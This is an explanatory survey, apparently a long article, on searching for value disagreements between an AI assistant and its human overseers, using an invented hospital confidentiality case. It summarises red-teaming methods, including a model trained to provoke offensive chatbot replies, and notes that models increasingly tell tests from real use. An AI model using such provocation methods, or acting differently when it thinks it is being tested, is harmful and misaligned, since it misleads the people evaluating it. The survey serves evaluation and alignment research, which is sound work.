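# Searching for Value Disagreements Between AI Systems and Their Overseers

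## What is compared, and why the cases must be searched for

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, give moral judgements as well as factual answers. If someone asks a model whether a nurse may lie to a frightened patient, it will often give a verdict and a reason. The people responsible for the model have their own views on such questions, and they have reason to find out where its judgements differ from theirs before anyone relies on it. Checking a few familiar questions is easy, but it is hard to find questions that nobody has thought to ask and on which the model and its overseers would disagree. Methods for finding them come partly from red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and partly from the safety testing of self-driving cars and other machines.

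A *case* is a described situation that someone can judge. A *verdict* is a judgement that an action in the case is right, wrong, permissible, or better or worse than another. The *target system* is the AI system under examination, and the *overseers* are the people whose considered verdicts it has to match. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish scenarios, which describe a situation, from labels, which record someone's judgement of it. They also separate normative ethics, the study of what makes an act right or wrong, from descriptive ethics, the study of how people in fact judge. Comparing verdicts is descriptive work, so it can show that two parties agree even when both are mistaken.

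A case in which the verdicts appear to differ is a *candidate disagreement*. It counts as a *value disagreement* only if the difference remains after the investigators have ruled out noise, misreading and differing beliefs about the facts.

### The hospital example

In an invented hospital governed by real rules, clinicians can consult an AI assistant. One clinician wonders whether to break a patient's confidence to warn someone else. The assistant and a panel of overseers each give a verdict on the disclosure.

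In the United States, guidance from HHS, the federal health department, allows clinicians to disclose patient information to someone reasonably able to do something about a serious and imminent threat, if they believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen it. Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, requires the benefits of disclosure to outweigh both the patient's and the public's interest in confidentiality, as the BMJ's *Can you breach a patient’s confidentiality* explains. The GMC's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* adds circumstances in which a doctor need not ask the patient first, such as danger to the doctor or an outbreak that leaves no time.

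These rules suggest that cases can vary in how bad, how likely and how soon the harm is, how many people face it, whether a warning would help, whether the clinician promised confidentiality, whether the patient has refused consent, and what the local law allows. The two cases below have verdicts made up for illustration.

| | The threat case | The genetic case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death by violence | A hereditary cancer that screening would probably catch early |
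| Likelihood | High: the patient has a plan and a weapon | About one in two that the patient's sister carries the variant |
| How soon | Tonight | Years or decades |
| Promise of silence | None | Given before the test |
| Proposed action | Call the police and the intended victim | Write to the sister, against the patient's wishes |
| Overseers' verdict | Permissible | Permissible |
| Assistant's verdict | Permissible | Wrong |

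As expected, the assistant and its overseers agree on the threat case. In the genetic case, the overseers' verdict has respectable support. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* accepts that confidentiality is not necessarily absolute when relatives face a high risk of serious but avoidable harm, though it allows a breach only when duties conflict and urges clinicians to consult colleagues or an ethics committee. An assistant that required the harm to be imminent before breaching confidentiality would reach the opposite verdict. It might weigh promises against health differently, or it might equally believe that American law governs the case, so for now the genetic case is only a candidate for a value disagreement.

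The table also assumes that the panel agrees on a single verdict, but real panels often don't. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about an adolescent seeking advice on sexual health. All three models tested favoured strict confidentiality, while the twelve physicians were split.

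### Why only verdicts can be compared

Neither the overseers nor the developers of the assistant can write down their values in full, so no one can compare the two sets of values by laying two documents side by side. The clinicians' written rules leave some decisions to judgement. HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* leaves the nature and severity of a threat for the health professional to judge, and adds that the regulator would not second-guess a belief held in good faith. The GMC's test requires that benefits "outweigh" but does not fix any weights. Other cases fall outside the rules. Zhand and Attwood (2018), in *Duty to Warn for Potential Risk of Psychological Harm*, report a psychiatric case in which the danger to the third party was psychological, and they found that the law had dealt mainly with bodily harm and gave physicians no guidance.

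Model specifications, the documents in which AI developers state how their models should behave, have the same problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios, each forcing a choice between values. It reports that specifications contain principles that contradict each other and passages too coarse to distinguish better answers from worse ones. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent in the scenarios where the models disagreed most. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the people who rate a model's answers, and the algorithms that train on those ratings, then have to resolve the conflicts themselves. The finished model's values are therefore not all written down. Asking the model to describe them would only produce more text, which might not match its verdicts.

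So the overseers compare verdicts, which leaves out the reasons behind them. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected labels and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models' labels often matched the human majority's, but their reasons placed different emphasis on harm, respect, promise-keeping and desert. The hospital could have this problem without noticing. Suppose the panel approves the warning in the threat case because it will save a life, and the assistant approves because the law permits it. Their verdicts will match until a case arises in which saving a life is unlawful. Comparing verdicts can expose the difference only if somebody finds such a case.

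### The search objective

Write *x* for a case, *M(x)* for the target system's verdict on it and *O(x)* for the overseers' verdict. Let *X* be the space of cases and *d* a measure of the distance between two verdicts. The task is to find

*x\** = arg max *d*(*M(x)*, *O(x)*), over all *x* in *X*,

that is, the case on which the verdicts lie furthest apart. If verdicts are a plain "permissible" or "wrong", *d* is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and every mismatch is a maximum. A quibble about a borderline case then ranks level with a disagreement about a massacre. A graded scale is more useful. With verdicts from −2 (clearly wrong) to +2 (clearly right), a distance of 4 means that each side is sure and they are sure of opposite things.

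Investigators can collect *M* quickly, since a model can answer thousands of cases in a day, but they must ask in a fixed way. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial edits to a dilemma changed models' verdicts little, but that retelling it from another person's point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, shifted the blame systematically. The instability was concentrated in borderline cases. *M(x)* therefore has to mean the verdict under a stated way of asking. That verdict is also given in a test, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

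*O* is slow and expensive. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, three models produced 3,744 answers to 1,248 multiple-choice questions on medical ethics, while each physician answered a random tenth of the questions. Multiple-choice questions are relatively quick to answer, and a panel that discusses each case before answering will get through far fewer.

*X* is too large for the panel to review in full. With five settings for each of the eight hospital factors, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. At ten minutes each, the panel would need about 65,000 hours. The number of factors is also arbitrary. The psychological harm that Zhand and Attwood describe would be a ninth, and nobody can show that the list is complete. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) met the same difficulty in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded".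 Their models' training data included Python code, yet they observed no requests for malicious code in nearly 39,000 attacks.

A search can query *M* freely but must use the overseers' time sparingly. It therefore generally uses a stand-in for *O* that is easy to query to guess where the verdicts will differ, then asks the overseers to judge the cases that seem most likely to produce a disagreement. A model that serves as the stand-in by predicting the overseers' verdicts is called a *surrogate overseer*.

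### Benchmark, sample and search

A benchmark is a fixed list of cases, usually with recorded human verdicts. It measures how often the target system matches those verdicts, which makes it good for comparing systems or tracking one over time. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short medical dilemmas and put them to five models in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. The models disagreed on 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. The set has no reference verdicts, so it supplies *M* for five systems but no *O*.

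Benchmarks that include human verdicts are less varied than their number suggests. Clausen and colleagues traced the vast majority of their 45 datasets to three, all of which rely mainly on Reddit and paid crowdworkers. High average agreement between models and people can also be misleading. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models reproduced human judgements only where people largely agreed with one another. A benchmark made up of such easy cases would miss the disagreements on harder ones.

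A random sample of ordinary cases, such as last year's confidentiality queries at the hospital, can be used to estimate how often the assistant and the panel would differ in everyday use, but it is poor at finding rare disagreements. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that it takes at least 1/ε trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. If the hospital's assistant departs from the panel once in 10,000 queries, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no disagreements. Last year's queries also won't include situations that have not yet arisen.

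An adversarial search chooses cases in order to find a disagreement, so it tests whether one exists and how large it can get. It can need far fewer trials than random testing. Uesato and colleagues tested software that kept a simulated human body standing. Random testing needed a median of 110,000 attempts to make the body fall once. They then trained a predictor of failure, mostly on the mistakes of earlier, clumsier versions of the software. Their search drew a batch of starting positions, ran only the one that the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the body fell. The median dropped to 33 attempts. In a driving simulator, it dropped from 1,000 to 5. Falls and crashes are easier to recognise than differences in values, so these ratios don't predict the gain for moral cases, but in both settings a real trial takes far more resources than a prediction.

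A search for disagreements does not measure how often they occur. Forty disagreements in a hundred hand-picked cases do not mean that the assistant is wrong 40% of the time. In safety engineering, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) both distinguish falsification (finding any failure), most-likely failure analysis (finding the failure that ordinary conditions would most probably produce) and failure probability estimation. The survey ties the probability estimate to acceptance and certification, because a regulator needs a number. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification tends to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space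 unexplored. For the hospital, the search could produce a hundred variants of the genetic case and no cases about epidemics.

### Origins

The earliest searches of this kind for language systems used people. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but that a classifier marked as safe. This is a search for disagreement between verdicts in almost the form given above. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages and sent the workers back for further rounds. When workers simply submitted offensive messages, 18.2% contained listed obscenities. When they had to beat the classifier, 2.6% did in the first round and 1.2% in the third, and the messages relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Ganguli and colleagues later had 324 crowdworkers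 try to provoke harmful replies in conversations with AI assistants, collecting 38,961 attacks. They declined to define "harmful" and had workers pick the more harmful of two replies at each turn. They described the manual approach as expensive and possibly slow, and about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions for a target chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive answers. The model wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive replies. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writer for provoking offence. In the most aggressive setting the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could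 see it reliably drew offensive replies. The classifier is an early surrogate for human judgement, and the results depend on it. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier raises false alarms, which people can weed out afterwards, but also misses real failures, which nobody then sees.

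## Establishing what the overseers think

The only way to check a surrogate, such as the classifier that Perez and colleagues used to flag offensive replies, is to compare it with verdicts from real people. Those verdicts must be reliable enough for a mismatch with the target system to be evidence of a real disagreement. If the hospital's panel members answer carelessly, or would answer differently next week, a search will produce many candidate disagreements that have nothing to do with the assistant.

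### Choosing and questioning the panel

The hospital has to decide whose verdicts count before it collects any. Patients and relatives may apply different standards from clinicians, who know the rules but don't live with the consequences in the same way. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of liberal and conservative raters who judge the tone of political content differently, though each group is consistent. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) concerns hate speech, where most raters may find a statement harmless although the group it targets does not. The hospital can see such disagreements if it stores each panel member's verdict and role as well as the panel's total.

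Each member should judge alone, before any discussion and before seeing the assistant's verdict. Discussion would hide how far the overseers differ, and knowing where a verdict came from can affect whether people accept it. Research on that effect grew out of the "moral Turing test", which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. A machine would pass the test if people could not tell its moral judgements from a human's (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*).

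*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) reports a study in which 230 participants read responses to moral scenarios, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5 models. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time in one set of responses and 71% in another. They agreed less with responses they believed were machine-written, yet in personal moral dilemmas they preferred the machine's responses. Because they were guessing at the source, they may have attributed some responses to a machine because they disagreed with them. Either way, once an overseer has seen the assistant's answer, their judgement is no longer independent of it. Removing the assistant's name would not be enough, since people can often recognise its style, so it is safer to show the panel only the case.

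### Undecided overseers and unstable answers

Some overseers will have no verdict to give. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes conflict, where strong considerations pull a person in opposite directions, from indifference, where nothing much favours either answer. A clinician torn between the promise to the patient and the sister's health is in conflict, while one asked whether to warn the sister by letter or by telephone may be indifferent. If they are forced to choose, both will appear to have reached a verdict. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

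The hospital should therefore offer "undecided" as an answer and ask what kind of indecision it is. It should not count the answer as half a vote for each side, because *Indecision Modeling* (2020) found that indecision does not behave like a coin flip between the options. The parties can also differ in whether they are undecided at all. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked people and language models which of two patients should receive a kidney, with flipping a coin as a third option. People used the coin flip across most scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option in four other ways. An assistant that is certain where its overseers are torn has not necessarily chosen the wrong action, so the hospital should count such cases separately.

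Some values will not show up in any single verdict. For example, an overseer might want breaches of confidentiality not to fall mainly on one ethnic group, and whether they do depends on what the assistant does across many cases. Flanigan and Si prove that answers to one case at a time cannot reveal the strongest priorities of this sort, so the panel has to state them separately.

People also change their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 404 people who compared kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when a comparison involved many trade-offs. *On The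 Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar design with up to ten sessions and far fewer participants.

Keswani and colleagues measure stability as how often a person gives their most frequent answer to a case, from 0.5 (no consistency) to 1. Repeating questions also lets the hospital separate wavering from lasting differences between people. Suppose two randomly chosen overseers disagree on a case 48% of the time, while one overseer asked twice changes their answer 20% of the time. If the repeated answers are independent, lasting differences between people account for the remaining 28 percentage points.

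### First reactions or considered verdicts

The hospital could ask its overseers for a verdict at once, or after a day's thought and a discussion. The main argument for waiting is that they are more likely to stand by the result. Someone who has reread the genetic case is less likely to miss the promise of silence, and may notice a conflict with an earlier verdict of their own. Keswani and colleagues add that some people form their preferences while making the choices, so their later answers may reflect a settled view they did not have at first.

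Reflection can also change a verdict without improving it. A confident speaker can sway a whole panel, so that ten opinions carry little more information than one. In the kidney study, longer response times were associated with slightly less stable answers, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult each comparison was. Some participants also relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and Keswani and colleagues argue that it is impossible to tell which from records of choices alone. First reactions are also closer to what a clinician would decide in the middle of a shift. Psychologists disagree about how sharp the line is between fast and deliberate moral judgement, as *The Moral Turing Test* discusses.

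Considered verdicts suit this search better, because the overseers want to find differences that would still trouble them after thinking. The hospital can protect against the drawbacks by collecting a private first verdict, allowing time and discussion, and then asking again in private. A case on which many members moved is weak evidence against the assistant. (Members who change their minds only after hearing the assistant's verdict raise a separate problem, since they may have been persuaded or may have spotted their own mistake.)

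### Why a majority label misleads

Suppose that 60% of a large group of overseers would call the disclosure in the genetic case permissible and 40% would call it wrong. Two overseers picked at random would disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, but an assistant that always answers "permissible" would disagree with a random overseer only 40% of the time. The assistant therefore appears to agree with the overseers more than they agree with one another, and it scores 100% against a majority label, even though it never gives the answer that 40% of them would give.

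Majority labels can misrepresent a large part of a panel of raters. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual raters with the majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When people labelled texts for disgust, 27 of the 82 raters scored below 0.3. Such disagreement is not necessarily due to carelessness. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work on judgements about language in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. Majority labels can also hide differences between AI systems. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that two models with the same accuracy against majority labels can differ greatly in how well they match the full spread of human answers.

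Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a system against each rater separately and averaging the scores. Even if a case has one objectively correct answer, so that disagreement among raters is error, they favour individual scoring when mistakes on obvious cases are worse than mistakes on borderline ones. The hospital would surely worry more about an assistant that got the threat case wrong than about one that erred on a borderline case, so it can use individual scoring without settling whether moral questions have objective answers.

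### Measuring disagreement when overseers split

Let *p* be the share of overseers who answer "permissible" and *s* the share of the assistant's answers that are "permissible" when investigators ask it repeatedly. The assistant differs from a random overseer with probability *p*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *p*). Two overseers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess disagreement:

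*E* = (*s* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

The alternative is to measure the distance between the two distributions of verdicts, |*s* − *p*|. The table applies both to some invented splits.

| Overseers (permissible / wrong) | Assistant | Differs from a random overseer | Overseers differ among themselves | Excess | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | Always "wrong" | 95% | 9.5% | +85.5 points | 95 points |
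| 60 / 40 | Always "wrong" | 60% | 48% | +12 points | 60 points |
| 60 / 40 | Always "permissible" | 40% | 48% | −8 points | 40 points |
| 60 / 40 | "Permissible" 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | Always "permissible" | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 points |

Excess disagreement is the better target for a search. It is high where the overseers largely agree and the assistant departs from them, and low where the assistant has taken a side in a dispute among the overseers. However, it can't detect overconfidence, because it is zero on an evenly split case whatever the assistant does. Distance does detect overconfidence, so it suits an assistant that is supposed to tell clinicians when an issue is contested. The two measures are closely related. If investigators start with the disagreement between the assistant and the overseers, then subtract half of the overseers' internal disagreement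 and half of the assistant's own, they get exactly (*s* − *p*)².

When there are more than two possible verdicts, investigators can use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each answer's share. It gives a shift from "clearly right" to "right" the same weight as a shift from "clearly right" to "clearly wrong", so the average gap between scores is more informative on the five-point scale.

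All these formulas assume that investigators know *p*, but a small panel gives only a rough estimate of it, as *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) notes of human ratings in general. If the wider group splits 60/40, a random panel of ten has about a 17% chance of producing a majority for the minority view and a 20% chance of a tie. Using the same ten people to set the standard and to score the assistant makes this worse, because the panel's random differences from the wider group affect both the standard and the score. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's raters into two groups, one to estimate how well any predictor could do and the other to score the actual predictor.

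A related check is the alternative annotator test, which *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used on a model that judged texts. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and compares both that person and the model with the remaining raters. Each of the 288 raters had judged only ten pairs, too few for a reliable result on any individual, so the researchers had to use a pooled figure. A hospital that wants to know whether its assistant falls within the normal range of its overseers should have each overseer judge many of the same cases.

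### How the match changes as consensus falls

Russo found that models match people mainly where people agree with one another, measuring the match by the distance between the distributions of human and model judgements. The data came from 22,451 posts, with 684,360 replies, from the second half of 2024 on a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models might have memorised the posts, and they tend to side with the narrator, so a language model retold each dilemma without the forum's typical wording. The same model checked every retelling three times for traces of the forum, and only 7.2% passed. The remaining 1,618 dilemmas, which had 51,776 human judgements, were divided into five nearly equal groups by level of consensus.

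For each dilemma, Russo queried a model as many times as there were human judgements, then took the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that answered "acceptable". The average difference was about 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models, all from 2024 or early 2025. A "council" that pooled several models' answers had the smallest average difference, 0.22. The difference was smallest where more than 90% of people agreed, and rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models on the dilemmas that divided people most.

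Part of that rise would occur even if a model always sided with the majority, because its difference would be at most 0.1 in the group with the most consensus and between 0.4 and 0.5 in the group with the least. The pattern therefore shows that models under-represent minority views, but it doesn't show that they would side against most people on a contested dilemma.

The reasons models gave suggest that they differ from people in more than decisiveness. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Russo then had the models judge according to sets of values sampled from the human replies. The average difference fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. The content of the human values seems to have mattered. Sampling by itself would narrow the difference on divided cases, because it adds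 variety to a model's answers, but value profiles based on a coarser psychological theory brought no improvement when sampled in the same way.

The people in this study were members of one English-speaking forum who chose which posts to answer and could read earlier replies before writing their own. They are a useful sample of opinion, but they are not the blind, independent panel the hospital needs.

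The kidney experiments give clearer evidence that the verdicts themselves differ. Dickerson and colleagues found that people chose against the majority 17.3% of the time and models only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time, which fits the pattern of decisiveness. In scenarios where people were nearly unanimous, the models agreed with them. But in contested scenarios, most models often preferred the patient whom most people had turned down, whereas a model that was simply too decisive would have sided with the majority. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent waiting.

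### Surrogate overseers

The simplest way to build a surrogate overseer is to describe the panel to a general language model, show it some past verdicts and ask it to predict the next one. Investigators can also train a model on human verdicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such model, Delphi, which learned from 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly by educated American crowdworkers. Delphi is a surrogate for those crowdworkers, and the hospital's panel may well think differently.

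A smaller amount of data from the right people can help a lot. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 kidney choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. The models had more trouble learning when people were undecided. When "flip a coin" was an option, the trained models chose it fairly often but in the wrong cases, missing more than 75% of those where people had been undecided.

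The surrogate should predict how the panel would split, because the measures above need *p*. Language models tend to predict too little disagreement. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulated respondents came close to people's average judgement of fairness but varied less around it than people did. A model can also have a low average error while missing how individuals differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict particular people's answers to personality questionnaires, and many models stayed close to a guess about the population as a whole. Inconsistent overseers are even harder to predict. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, models trained on individuals had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent.

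A surrogate is likely to err most on unfamiliar cases. A trained model predicts best on inputs that resemble its training data, and Schröder and colleagues argue that for language models, similar wording matters more than similar meaning. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychology experiments and changed a few words in each to shift its meaning. People and models then rated the actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but roughly 0.5 to 0.6 on the reworded ones.

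In one scenario, someone closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. When the neighbour was changed to an elderly mosquito, the average human rating rose from −2.36 to +1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.47 to −3.28. Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, did little better than the general model it was built on. All four models are now several generations old, and current ones probably handle the mosquito version better. People's ratings also varied more on the odd scenarios, and their judgements may be less reliable when a case is far-fetched. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to today's surrogates. The reason for expecting a drop still applies, though, because searching for disagreements nobody has thought of means deliberately seeking out unfamiliar cases.

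A surrogate hides a disagreement when it makes the same mistake as the target system, which is the danger Perez and colleagues warned of. Resnick and colleagues show with a numerical example how a flawed reference can hide mistakes. If the reference is right on 90% of items, a perfect system will match it 90% of the time, but so will a system that is right on only 80%, if it repeats all the reference's mistakes and adds as many of its own. A hospital that built its surrogate and its assistant from the same model would run this risk. Both might treat every promise of confidentiality as binding unless the danger was imminent, and the search would count the genetic case as agreement.

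### Auditing the surrogate

To find such errors, investigators have to send the panel a random sample of all the cases the surrogate has scored, including those where it predicted agreement. The audited cases must stay out of the surrogate's training data.

The audit can also correct the surrogate's overall figures. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply a method called prediction-powered inference. Let *f* be the surrogate's prediction for a case and *y* the panel's result. With *N* cases in the whole pool and *n* in the audit, the corrected average is

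(average of *f* over all *N* cases) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* audited cases).

Suppose the surrogate predicts a disagreement in 5% of 10,000 generated cases. In a random audit of 300 of them, it predicts disagreement in 4% and the panel finds it in 7%. The surrogate's rate is 3 percentage points too low in the audit, so the corrected estimate is 5% + 3% = 8%. This estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is badly biased, because the audit measures the bias and the correction removes it. This works only if the audited cases come from the same population as the generated cases. For example, an audit of last year's ordinary queries would not correct predictions about invented epidemics.

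The correction only slightly reduces the number of human verdicts needed to estimate how often disagreements occur. If the surrogate explains a fraction *R*² of the variation in the panel's results, *n* audited cases give about as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − *R*²) cases would without it. With an *R*² of 0.10, 300 audited cases are equivalent to about 333. Across 83 questions from two large American surveys, Wei and Zhu found gains of about 7% to 12% from models trained on survey data, and smaller gains from language models. The correction also applies only to the average and leaves the prediction for any single case as unreliable as before, so the panel still has to judge each candidate disagreement.

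Investigators can audit some kinds of case more heavily than others, as long as they weight the results to match the pool. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) works out which judgements are most worth sending to people when an AI has already assessed all of them. It gives priority to those where human opinion varies in ways the AI's output doesn't track, and where that variation affects the final decision. A large gap between the AI and people is not enough to justify human review, because a constant bias is easy to correct. In a test on 3,408 conference papers, human assessments of three well-chosen aspects predicted reviewers' scores almost as well as assessments of all ten, while choosing the aspects with the largest disagreement did substantially worse. A language model extracted those human assessments from written reviews, which probably makes the result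 look better than it is.

The hospital needs only a small audit if its surrogate rates every disclosure half a point too harshly, but it needs many more human verdicts on cases involving promises if the surrogate gives the same rating whether or not the clinician promised silence.

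## Generating test cases with models

A surrogate overseer can score thousands of cases in a day, so the hospital needs thousands of cases. Combining the settings of the hospital's eight factors produces only lists such as "likely harm, years away, promise given", which neither a clinician nor an assistant can judge until they are written up as situations with people in them. Language models can do that writing cheaply. Investigators can give a model a template to fill in, describe a behaviour and ask for a suite of tests, or let the model talk to the target system and develop the case during the conversation.

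### Templates built from causal structure

Psychologists often study moral judgement with short stories, changing one feature at a time. In the best-known story, a runaway trolley threatens several workers, and someone can divert it onto a track with fewer. Such stories are well controlled but few, while the large collections of dilemmas from the internet are uneven in quality. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tried to combine control with scale. It described each dilemma with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, and used GPT-4 to write stories that fit the graph.

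The template varies whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or would happen whatever the person does, and whether the person acts to cause it or fails to prevent it.

GPT-4 first wrote the parts of each scenario: an action open to a named person, the harm it requires, the good it achieves, a second cause of the same harm that the person could prevent, and an outside cause that nobody could prevent. It then turned these parts into sentences, which the researchers joined into stories. The stories varied in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the person caused it or failed to prevent it. Each scenario therefore yielded eight stories, and 50 scenarios yielded 400. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which means closing it to residents for a while. In the unavoidable version,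 a city mandate would close the park anyway. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor does not stop it. GPT-4 could not reliably tell a means from a side effect when it wrote both versions at once, so the researchers requested them separately and supervised that first stage by hand.

For the hospital's genetic case, the harm is that the sister learns of the patient's illness, and the good is that she gets screened. The template could look like this:

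| Feature | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the harm | Means: the letter gives the patient's test result so that the sister understands her risk | Side effect: the letter offers her a test without naming anyone, but she will guess whose result prompted it |
| Avoidability | Avoidable: she will not hear of the illness unless the letter goes out | Unavoidable: a bill already in the post will reveal the illness, though not that it is hereditary |
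| Conduct | Act: the clinician sends the letter | Omission: a colleague is about to send it, and the clinician does not intervene |

The choice of a bill matters here. If an aunt were about to tell the sister everything instead, the patient would lose their privacy and the sister would get her warning whether or not the letter was sent. The letter would then do both less harm and less good, and either change could alter the verdict.

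Fränken and colleagues first had 80 people rate the harms and benefits separately, to check that the mild and severe versions differed as intended. In the main experiment, 100 people judged 80 stories from ten scenarios, with 20 ratings per story. The researchers used only mild harms, because severe ones can hide the effects of other factors. On a five-point scale, people rated the conduct 0.09 points less permissible when the harm was a means to an end and 0.24 points less permissible when it was avoidable. The researchers had expected people to judge acts more harshly than omissions. Acts were instead rated 0.08 points more permissible, but the researchers report no clear effect.

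GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, showed much the same pattern. The project's poster, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.58 between the models' ratings and people's. When asked whether the person intended the harm, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating, which left little variation to compare.

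These effects are small, and Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers filled in facts the stories left out. Someone might assume that another architect would renovate the park if Noor didn't, so the "avoidable" harm would not seem avoidable. Also, in the omission stories, Noor failed to stop a colleague, which may feel different from failing to stop a trolley. The hospital can test for this by asking a few readers of each version what they assumed.

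Controlled variation can show *which consideration* the two sides weigh differently. Let *x*₀ and *x*₁ be versions of a case that differ in one feature. The feature changes the assistant's rating by *M*(*x*₁) − *M*(*x*₀) and the overseers' by *O*(*x*₁) − *O*(*x*₀), so the difference in how much it matters to them is

[*M*(*x*₁) − *M*(*x*₀)] − [*O*(*x*₁) − *O*(*x*₀)].

Suppose that on the scale from −2 to +2, the panel rates the letter +1.0 when it names nobody and +0.6 when it gives the patient's result, while the assistant rates the two versions +0.5 and −1.5. Using the result as a means lowers the panel's rating by 0.4 points and the assistant's by 2.0, a difference of −1.6. If the assistant were half a point harsher about every letter, the difference would be zero. A single mismatched verdict can't show whether the assistant is harsher in general or objects more to using the result as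 a means, because anything in the story could have caused the mismatch. The method works less well near the ends of the scale. If both sides already rate a letter −2, an extra objection can't lower either rating.

Each scenario contains four pairs of stories for each feature, so 50 scenarios provide 200 pairs to average over. The model that writes the stories also doesn't need to be good at judging them, as the poster points out. But a template can only vary what its designers put in. If the assistant and the panel disagree about whether a dead patient's wishes still count, stories about letters to a living patient's sister won't reveal it, however many the model writes.

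### Suites generated from a described behaviour

Sometimes the investigators have only a suspicion. Perhaps a few clinicians have noticed that the assistant takes promises very seriously. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source tool of the same name, released by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for turning a described behaviour into a suite of tests. The user writes a seed, a configuration file that contains the description, any example transcripts, the choice of models and other settings. The hospital might describe the behaviour as "treats a promise of confidentiality as binding unless someone is in immediate danger". Bloom then works through four stages:

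1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might appear. For the hospital, this account might separate refusing to disclose from merely advising caution.
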